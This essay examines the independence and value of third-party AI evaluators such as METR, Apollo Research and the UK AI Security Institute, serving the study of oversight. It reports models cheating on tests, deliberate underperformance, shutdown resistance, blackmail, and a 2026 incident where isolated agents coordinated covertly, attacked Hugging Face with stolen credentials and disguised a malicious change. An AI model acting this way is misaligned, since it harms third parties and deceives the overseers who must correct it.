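The usual reply to the diversion argument is that evaluators are building something that regulation will need. One commenter under Alfour's essay called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators hesitate to pass a rule when nobody knows how to carry it out. They could create a powerful agency and let it work out the technical details later, as with medicines, but that takes more political will and risks producing a slow bureaucracy that achieves little. On enforcement, another commenter argued that if competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make voluntary cooperation mandatory.

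This is a good reply for rules that depend on what a model can do. A ban on releasing models that can carry out serious cyberattacks by themselves is hard to apply unless somebody can test for that ability. The reply also has some practical support, since METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under EU law.

The reply doesn't work for every rule. A tax on AI chips, a limit on the computing power used in training, a moratorium on data centres or a law that makes developers pay for the damage they cause doesn't require measuring a model's behaviour. Someone who wants a complete ban on superintelligence, as ControlAI does, may still need inspectors to count chips, but has much less use for a test of whether a model deceives its users. So part of the disagreement about evaluations is about which regulation to aim for.

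Even good tests may not be enough to support the rules that depend on them. Leicht gives the example of a rule that bars a lab from deploying a model if its scheming passes a set threshold. He expects that safety advocates would say a model had crossed the threshold as soon as a tester elicited any scheming, while opponents of regulation would dismiss the same result as a toy example. He recommends more tests of what models tend to do without prompting, and more explanation of how much real harm a capability would add.

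Leicht also sees a danger in building up tests before there are laws that rely on them. Each time an evaluator reports something worrying and the lab releases the model anyway, people get more used to ignoring such reports. He argues that if evaluators' results reveal serious present danger, they should be demanding that development stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, he thinks the dramatic presentation is overblown and will make a later warning easier to dismiss. An opponent of regulation could say that the testers worried about o1, OpenAI released it, and nothing terrible happened.

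This seems more likely than silence to lead to weak regulation, because people only have to notice that nothing followed from the test, not feel reassured by it. Leicht proposes a fairly simple remedy. Evaluators, or a neutral body that combines their findings, would end each report with a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and say whether the concern was about the present model or its successors. Outsiders could then check later whether anyone had raised a false alarm. Evaluators may be reluctant, since a recommendation requires them to judge what risk is acceptable as well as take measurements.

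### The burden of proof

Alfour would object to evaluations even if nobody had been misled and no money had been diverted, because he thinks they put the burden of proof on the wrong side. His argument starts from the public warning by leading AI experts in 2023 that the technology carried a risk of extinction. Those experts disagree about how likely extinction is, when the most dangerous systems will arrive and how to make them safe. He argues that when the people who understand a technology best can't agree on whether it will kill everyone, its developers should have to stop until they can show that it won't, whereas evaluators let development continue until somebody shows that a specific system is dangerous.

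The limits of testing make this objection more serious. A model can pass its tests and still have a dangerous ability, so a system that stops only the models that fail will let some dangerous ones through. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, argues that evaluations also can't reliably forecast what future models will be able to do.

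A small calculation shows how much comfort a clean test should give. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has some dangerous ability, and let d be the probability that the test finds the ability if it is there. Assume that the test never reports an ability that the model lacks. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the ability is present anyway is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

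If p is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a clean result from a test that catches half of the dangerous models (d = 0.5) lowers the probability to about 5.3%. A clean result from a test that catches 90% of them lowers it to about 1.1%. A clean result from a mediocre test therefore justifies slightly more confidence in the model, but a reader who assumed the test was excellent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five. Nobody knows d for most real evaluations, and it probably falls when models can recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

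The formula also shows why the two sides can agree on the evidence and disagree about the release. Someone who needs a reason to block the model won't see one at 5.3%, because the testers found nothing. Alfour wants proof "beyond a shadow of doubt" that a research programme won't kill everyone, and by that standard even 1.1% would be far too high. Few industries could literally meet such a demanding standard, though it is also rare for an industry's leading experts to warn that its product might end humanity.

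One commenter replied that evaluators didn't shift the burden of proof. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, people may generally do what no law forbids. Anyone who wants AI regulated has to convince legislators, and until they succeed, developers need no permission. The commenter is right about the law. No rule ever required OpenAI to prove that a model was safe, so METR and Apollo can't have reversed one.

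Alfour could reasonably answer that he is talking about what people ought to demand. An evaluator that says only "we found no dangerous capability" may help to make the existing default look natural. But testing a model doesn't commit the tester to that default. Habryka criticized the strategy but thanked METR's staff for becoming more public and calling directly for regulation. Barnett and Thiergart set out the limits of evaluations but call them an important part of AI governance in the same paper, and their institute wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. An evaluator could add one sentence to each report saying that a clean result doesn't establish that a model is safe and that the developer should have to establish it. That would meet much of this objection with almost no downside for the evaluator, unless the lab then refused to work with it.

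### How the burden moved for medicines

The same commenter compared AI with American drug regulation. In this account, companies could once sell whatever they liked, and regulation grew in the early and middle 20th century. In 1962, with those earlier rules in place and after a public outcry over a disaster, the government required manufacturers to prove that drugs were safe and effective. The comparison is useful, but it omits a step in the history that matters here.

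The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs but didn't require approval before sale. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The burden of showing safety therefore moved to manufacturers 24 years earlier than the commenter suggests. Even then, a company could generally begin selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

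The 1962 amendments followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. They required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the FDA simply didn't respond. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its evidence of safety was inadequate. She didn't have to prove that the drug was harmful. An AI evaluator who thinks a lab's evidence is inadequate can say so but can't block the release.

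*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) likewise says that the established testing regimes in other fields emerged in response to crises. Campaigners can point out that good chemistry wasn't enough to move the burden without public anger. Evaluators can point out that Congress had an agency with trained reviewers to give the new powers to. Barnes says that if political will becomes much stronger, part of METR's purpose is to help turn it into a better-informed response.

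The analogy is weaker on what the tests can show. A drug company can run a trial on people who resemble future patients and count the side effects, whereas AI evaluators are trying to rule out rare behaviour in systems that may detect that they are being tested. If Alfour is right about the stakes, the first great AI disaster also might not leave a legislature able to learn from it.

### What current laws require

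Alfour supports the third premise with a document in which Apollo explained how its work was supposed to help. The document's first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent outside audits, and that they would require action after worrying results. "There is no such regulation," Alfour writes. A commenter replied with a list of AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. But a law can regulate AI without requiring either thing Apollo assumed, so the list alone doesn't show whether Alfour is right.

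The European Union's rules come closest to refuting him. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice describes one way to comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models, in addition to its own staff. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one already shown to be acceptable, and when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

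A bad result has consequences under these rules, but the evaluator doesn't decide them. A signatory promises not to go ahead with a model if the signatory itself judges the risks unacceptable. The European Commission can also order a developer under the Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so an outside report could lead to a binding order if the Commission chose to act on it.

| Measure | Outside assessment | When | Duty to act on a bad result |
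| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Required of developers that sign the code's safety chapter, with exceptions | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 | The signatory must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable; the Commission can order restrictions or a recall |
| California's SB 53 | Not required; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | In force since January 2026 | No automatic duty, but large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks |
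| FRONTIER Act | Would create licensed verification organisations | Still a proposal in Congress in August 2026 | Freedman and Hadfield describe no power to block a release |
| White House accord | Calls for an external "auditor or evaluator" | Signed in September 2026 | None that is legally enforceable |

The proposed FRONTIER Act is the measure most directly aimed at the gap that Alfour describes. Freedman and Hadfield explain that technical experts outside the labs would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They cite the incidents of summer 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems because the companies chose to disclose it. No independent institution had the job of finding out. They also point out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft are ready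 to fly. They expect licensing to create a market that attracts engineers and auditors, and eventually insurers, who currently have no trusted outside basis for pricing the risk.

Insurance could give a failed verification some force even without a ban, because the lab might have to pay more for cover or go without it. But the essay mostly describes verification as a source of trust. If a law created an official mark of approval but gave the verifier no way to enforce a refusal, Alfour would have stronger grounds for complaint than he does now, because the first premise would be more plausible and the third would still be true.

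Alfour's statement that no such regulation exists is therefore too strong for Europe, but it still fairly describes the voluntary arrangements under which most of the work discussed so far took place. He also believes that no outside evaluation has ever blocked, delayed or constrained a release. That is a claim about past events and needs separate evidence.

### The value of imperfect tests

The fourth premise requires a comparison that depends on how labs would behave without evaluators, but part of the argument is about the tests themselves. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim thinks that critics expect too much of the tests. He says the alternative to poor measurement has usually been to rely on general impressions or to let the industry regulate itself. In his view, even a bad evaluation gives some information if the people who receive it understand what it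 measured. The calculation above supports this view, including the condition about understanding. A test that catches half of the dangerous models is worth having, and becomes a liability mainly when people think it catches nearly all of them.

Alfour doesn't reject all testing either. He says ControlAI has mostly stopped citing the evaluators, but it still uses a report by Palisade, an AI research group, on models that resisted being shut down. It also cites Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Both are experiments on how models behave, and the second comes from a lab. A sympathetic commenter went further and said that the money given to METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade. The complaint seems to be about outsiders testing each new model with the lab's permission shortly before release, with the results appearing alongside the launch. Striking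 demonstrations aimed at the public don't raise the same worry, though researchers may be tempted to exaggerate them.

*Measuring is not enough anymore* says METR's time-horizon chart may help cause the progress it records, by guiding investors and giving labs a target. This harm does not depend on the chart reassuring anyone. The author compares the chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore said his law became somewhat self-fulfilling because companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly. The author contributed to METR's tests and now feels less proud of that work.

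A commenter objected that METR published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the earlier models that already fitted the trend. The commenter also thinks that progress depends more on computing power and data than on people's expectations. The first point is right but applies only to the early part of the curve. The second leaves out that somebody has to pay for the computing power, and Sequoia's enthusiasm shows that at least some investors noticed the chart. Nobody knows how much extra money it attracted.

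*Measuring is not enough anymore* doesn't call for METR to close, and praises most of its other work, including its tests of monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing closely enough to catch misbehaviour. These tests show a lab what it should fix when it scores badly, whereas a bad score on a general capability test mostly shows that it should build a stronger model.

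## How independent the evaluators are

METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute all stress that independent evaluation is important. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour argues that none of them is close to independent. His complaint covers several kinds of dependence, since an evaluator can depend on a lab in at least five ways: the lab may pay for the work, control access to the model, limit the scope of the test, approve the report before publication, or exchange staff with the evaluator. METR, for example, takes no money from the labs, but it has signed agreements that let a lab block parts of its reports.

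### How an honest report can lean towards the lab

Payment matters because evaluators often have to choose between defensible readings of the same data. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it threw out the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that needed the client's next contract might have published only one of them, and could have sincerely believed that it was the best one. (It isn't obvious which figure OpenAI would have liked, since a high one is both a warning and an advertisement.)

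Control over access lets a lab choose among evaluators. Suppose that honest evaluators differ in temperament, so that some lean towards alarm and others towards reassurance, and that these leanings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A lab that tries two evaluators and keeps the more reassuring one will end up, on average, with an evaluator who leans towards reassurance by

σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

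If the lab chooses among five evaluators, the average lean rises to about 1.16σ. This can happen without anyone lying, and each evaluator's reports would look the same as if the lab had chosen at random.

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found low risk from models greatly speeding up AI research and from models surviving on their own outside human control. It did not assess the wider danger of a model sabotaging the lab that built it, partly because a convincing assessment might have needed much deeper collaboration with OpenAI. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it said it had not verified, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR was open about these limits, but OpenAI's decisions about what to share still affected which questions it could answer.

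A lab's right to approve publication can affect a report even if the lab never uses it. An evaluator who knows that the lab's lawyers will read the draft may drop a doubtful sentence to avoid an argument. Staff ties can also affect a report subtly. An evaluator who used to work at a lab may share its ideas about which failures are worth testing for, or may not want to embarrass friends and possible future employers.

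### METR's agreements from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude left nearly all of this control with the labs. Besides the non-disclosure agreement described earlier, the testers had limited access to GPT-4, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. They couldn't train the model further and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version had improvements, such as handling longer texts, that were relevant to some of the weaknesses the testers had seen. It said a reliable judgment would need more experiments.

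METR later discussed this clarification in an online exchange with an Anthropic employee, who thought no outside group could yet carry out a proper audit. METR said it had written the clarification partly because it didn't want to "accidentally safety-wash". It admitted that it was short of staff, but said the labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle.

By the GPT-5 evaluation of August 2025, METR could publish a detailed report, but only with OpenAI's approval. Sato, a METR staff member, later said the redactions included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI, and details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to this checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Readers therefore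 couldn't fully examine some of the evidence behind METR's confidence. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR explained these terms more fully in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and would not cover conclusions about safety. METR says it made no changes it considered problematic. But it also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

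The agreements behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR more freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report, but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

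The companies still had considerable power over the evidence. Until a company approved non-public information for the report, it could have left the project without the public finding out. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't always mark these removals.

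METR also describes how its need for good working relationships affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak, marginal claims is normal editing, but the comparisons would have helped readers who wanted to know which company was the most careless.

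When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, it again needed OpenAI's review and approval to publish. Its access to information had improved since the GPT-4 pilot. OpenAI gave it both the final model and a less restricted version, along with the model's unedited reasoning. Its publication rights had not improved as much, and an evaluator can evidently lose the editorial independence it had under an earlier agreement.

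### Who pays METR

METR reported in *Updates* on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. Most of its money comes from foundations, pooled funds and individual donors, and it also lists the UK AI Security Institute as a supporter. It earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office.

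METR has tightened its policy on donations from lab employees. In an earlier appeal for funds in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such gifts below half of its funding. METR now says it can't accept any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier lab. This change removed a real weakness, because the old limit would have let lab employees provide 49% of the budget.

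METR accepts free use of the labs' models, which can be worth a lot. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens, or fragments of text, for each attempt at a task. Some labs also provide free access for research unrelated to any particular evaluation. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said this access, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

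The $71 million only partly reduces this dependence. METR could pay for models that are already on sale, and Barnes says it needs money to compete with the labs for staff, but donations can't buy access to a model that a lab hasn't released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three, which had no company involvement, covered Chinese models with public weights, from DeepSeek and Qwen.

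Donors can also bias an evaluator. Many of METR's supporters probably give because they think AI could be very dangerous, and a worrying result may help fundraising more than a dull one. Labs exert pressure in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

### Apollo Research and the UK institute

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite position on payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo argues that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, where assessors get paid. It refuses any work in which the fee depends on the result, and won't take other grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a lab from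 taking part in that lab's evaluation.

These rules prevent the crudest conflicts, such as a bonus for a clean result or an evaluator who owns shares in the lab. They can't remove the hope of another contract, because a disappointed client can hire somebody else next time. An advantage of Apollo's approach is that the labs pay for the testing of their own products. Alfour's complaint that evaluators use charitable and public money to test the labs' models for free applies much better to METR than to Apollo.

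Epoch AI's *Support us* describes a mix of the two approaches. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes some from large AI companies, including Google. It worked with OpenAI on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, though that is not its aim.

The UK institute is publicly funded, so no lab can cut its budget, but a ministry that wants investment from AI companies might prefer not to quarrel with them. Alfour points out that the institute described its partnership with Google DeepMind as part of a wider collaboration on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress". Nothing Alfour cites shows that ministers have changed a result.

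Apollo and the institute are funded differently, but their terms for access and publication are similar. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the terms for one model that both groups tested in 2025. Both received an early version and looked for misaligned behaviour, such as scheming or attempts at self-preservation. They could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company also wrote its own summary of their main findings.

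| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Donors, with a small public contract; labs provide free model use | Generally the party that commissions the work, at market rates | British taxpayers |
| Who grants access | The lab, unless the model is already public | The lab | The lab |
| What sets the scope | METR chooses its methods; the lab decides what non-public evidence it can use | Misaligned behaviour, in an early version of the 2025 model | Misaligned behaviour, in an early version of the 2025 model |
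| Who approves publication | The lab for some reports; METR alone for the *Frontier Risk Report* | Company review and possible redaction in the 2025 case | Company review and possible redaction in the 2025 case |
| Staff ties | Its founder worked at OpenAI and DeepMind | Two founders left for Goodfire, and at least one employee for Google DeepMind | Senior staff previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

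Apollo also restricts its own publications, because some research on dangerous behaviour could help people cause harm. It starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify making anything more open. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which lab's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules make labs more willing to share secrets, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to notice if a report has become too gentle.

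### Whether evaluators keep quiet to protect their access

Alfour's most serious allegation about independence is that unnamed insiders told him they "can't say or do anything publicly against AI Corporations" without losing access to models. A commenter who disagreed with much of his essay thought this was a far better criticism than his remarks about who knows whom. But Alfour doesn't say how many people told him this, where they worked, or whether a lab had threatened them. The insiders may well have good reasons to stay anonymous, but nobody else can check what they said.

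Taken literally, the claim is false of METR. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them.

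Public criticism evidently doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with a lab. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, and in October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR weeks after METR's president testified to the US Senate about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

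METR is a favourable case, though. It is the best-known private evaluator, and a lab that dropped it after a critical report would attract unwelcome attention. A small group with one or two clients could lose its access without anyone noticing. The public record also can't show which reports went unwritten or whether a company left METR's pilot early. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, who then have to decide which terms they can accept with dignity.

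A milder version of the allegation has better support, because METR has confirmed part of it. METR let companies withdraw quietly and avoided comparing them, and it said it made such choices partly because it needed good relationships. A reader commented under the *Frontier Risk Report* that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was a reasonable summary of the pilot, and all the evidence for it came from METR.

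Researchers could confidentially survey current and former evaluation staff about whether they had dropped a finding because of how they expected a lab to react. They could then compare answers from evaluators of different sizes and with different contracts. Evaluators could also agree to publish a yearly count of the assessments that labs had cancelled or blocked, which would reveal those that ended without public notice while keeping the details confidential.

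### Former lab staff as judges

No one disputes that staff move between labs and evaluators. METR's founder worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with lab employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

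Alfour says that a few senior people from industry could be an advantage, but that the whole pattern worries him. If evaluators and lab staff share friends and career prospects, he expects them to have the same biases and test for the same failures. He also mentions that the head of safety at the former US AI Safety Institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. A commenter who largely agreed with the essay found this example irritating, because the house-share was nine years old and Alfour hadn't shown that it had affected anyone's work.

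The usual reply is that very few people know how to do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. One of Alfour's critics made the same point about the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which needs people who understand Wall Street. That critic thought it was better to criticize evaluators for what they had done than for whom they knew.

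Alfour answered that association is still evidence, because friends who choose to live together are more likely than strangers to think alike, even if some of them disagree. He also argued that people hide their bad conduct, so outsiders have to rely on whatever else they can see. Both points are correct, but they justify only mild suspicion. METR told the public that Anthropic hadn't supported its case, which is much stronger evidence about METR than its founder's career is.

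Evaluators' conduct is less useful for detecting shared blind spots. If nobody at an evaluator has thought of a danger, there will be no softened paragraph or suspicious silence to find. Another commenter made a similar point, saying that evaluators and lab staff belong to one big social cluster with similar beliefs, and wanted a competent evaluation group with no connection to it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, noted that academics and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. They may know less about how labs work, but they could read the same evidence and list the tests they think are missing. If those tests covered important dangers that the usual evaluators had overlooked, Alfour's worry about a shared culture would have much better support.

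### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 study of pollution audits in India by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported the results to the regulator.

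The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly left about half of the plants under the old system and changed the rules for the others in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, so auditors had no client to please.
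- Separate technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate, judged by the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through reductions at the worst polluters.

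The pollution result matters because better reports don't automatically change behaviour. Gujarat's regulator could impose expensive penalties, including closing a plant, and concentrated on the most serious violations, so once auditors reported truthfully, owners of very dirty plants had a reason to clean them up. A more accurate report about an AI model may have less effect where no authority can act on it.

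The Gujarat experiment changed several incentives together, so it can't show that central payment alone would have been enough. This limits its use as a defense of METR's approach. METR has removed direct payment by the labs, but they still choose whether to work with METR, and nobody regularly repeats its tests on unreleased models. Apollo's rule against fees that depend on results doesn't solve these problems either. Gujarat's auditors knew that the plant would choose its next auditor, which gave them a reason to pass it even though they weren't openly charging extra for a pass.

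Random assignment would be hard to copy in full because the field is small and evaluators have different specialities. It would make little sense, for example, to pick Apollo over SecureBio by lot to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. But a neutral body could draw at random among the groups qualified for a particular kind of test, provided the labs accepted whichever group it drew. The lottery would become more useful as new groups joined.

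Back-checks look easier to adopt. A second team could repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of a model, without knowing the original scores. But AI tests are less precise than measurements of smoke. METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, which doesn't include the disagreement about cheating. Two careful teams could therefore get quite different answers, and a single back-check would rarely reveal a slight bias. Repeated checks could show whether one evaluator's estimates were consistently more favourable than another's.

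Nobody has produced evidence that METR, Apollo or the UK institute reports false numbers, the way Gujarat's auditors often did under the old rules. The Gujarat finding that applies best to AI evaluators is that auditors' reports improved when the rules changed, without anyone first having to find more honest auditors.

### Pooled funding

In the article that traced safety inspection back to the German brewery explosion, Koivula and Tlaie also propose a fund resembling part of the Gujarat reform. Frontier labs would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, comparable to the average audit fee of a large American company. The contribution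 would grow with the industry, so a company that invested $200 billion in a year would owe $100 million.

Koivula and Tlaie use the collapse of the energy company Enron to explain why they want to separate the money from the client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Their fund would deal with that kind of dependence. They also propose that assessors have to move on from a company after a set period, as company auditors must in Britain. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

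The proposal is weaker on access. If the fund chose an assessor whom a lab disliked, the lab could share as little as possible unless membership obliged it to cooperate. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money, after which an independent nonprofit would run the fund. That may be the quickest way to start, but critics would reasonably ask who had written the fund's rules. A government could avoid this problem by collecting the contribution as a levy, which would require a law.

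A fund would probably help small evaluators the most. METR can already raise tens of millions of dollars from donors, while a new group with no reputation may have to choose between taking a lab's money and closing. More evaluators with secure funding would also make random assignment easier.

### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has tried to improve evaluators' working terms with a voluntary standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about those conditions and conflicts of interest. The answers let readers compare what an evaluator needed with what it got. Without SecureBio's disclosure under the standard, for example, readers might never have learned how little time the evaluator had with OpenAI's Astra, or that it had reduced the scope of its assessment.

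That case also shows that the standard can do little by itself, since SecureBio disclosed the problem but didn't get more time. SecureBio has also published its own principles, which expand on AEF-1 and apply to all its model assessments. If all the leading evaluators refused to work below an agreed minimum, a lab in a hurry would find it harder to replace one of them with a more accommodating one, but it might then release the model with no outside test.

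Another standard covers how labs report the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to explain in their model reports what each evaluation tests, how they ran it, and how the result affected their decisions. They began with tests of chemical and biological dangers. The group includes people from METR and SecureBio, so some evaluators are helping to write the rules for how labs describe this testing. A lab that followed such a standard would find it harder to quote a reassuring score without also reporting how it ran the test.

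Governments and labs have written their own guidance. UK AISI says that an international network of government institutes has completed its first best-practice document for outside evaluators, which should make their results easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, provide independent methods and add expertise that the company lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves each company considerable discretion.

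The network's guidance also states an aim that critics will dislike. In the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, say they want to "build trust and support confident adoption" and regard outside evaluators as crucial to this. Public trust is good if the tests deserve it. But an institute with a mandate to encourage adoption may find it awkward to publish a result that should discourage it, and some member governments want their own AI industries to grow.

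## The assessors placed inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies as embedded assessors, with roughly the access of an employee. This was more than any earlier agreement had given evaluators. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had let three outsiders into its offices to investigate.

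### The Hugging Face investigation

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR reported in late August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given nearly all, and possibly all, of the attackers tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

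The investigators also found that some agents recruited others that had almost used up their computing budgets, arguing that one agent's sacrifice could benefit hundreds. One agent noticed that another had uploaded malicious files and decided not to get involved. The investigators estimated that 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym couldn't be hacked in the intended way, which may have pushed the agents towards cheating.

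OpenAI limited the investigation to what happened between 7 and 13 July, although the agents had started earlier and carried on afterwards. It also limited the team to seven questions, which left out why the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The team couldn't send prompts to the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

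Three people could not read all the transcripts in the time they had, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's expense. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the attack. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In one episode, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised the episode didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second AI check the summary, it replied that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying. The investigators didn't catch either AI in a plain lie, and had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose.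 They caught this error because they looked at the episode again, and nobody knows how many similar errors they missed.

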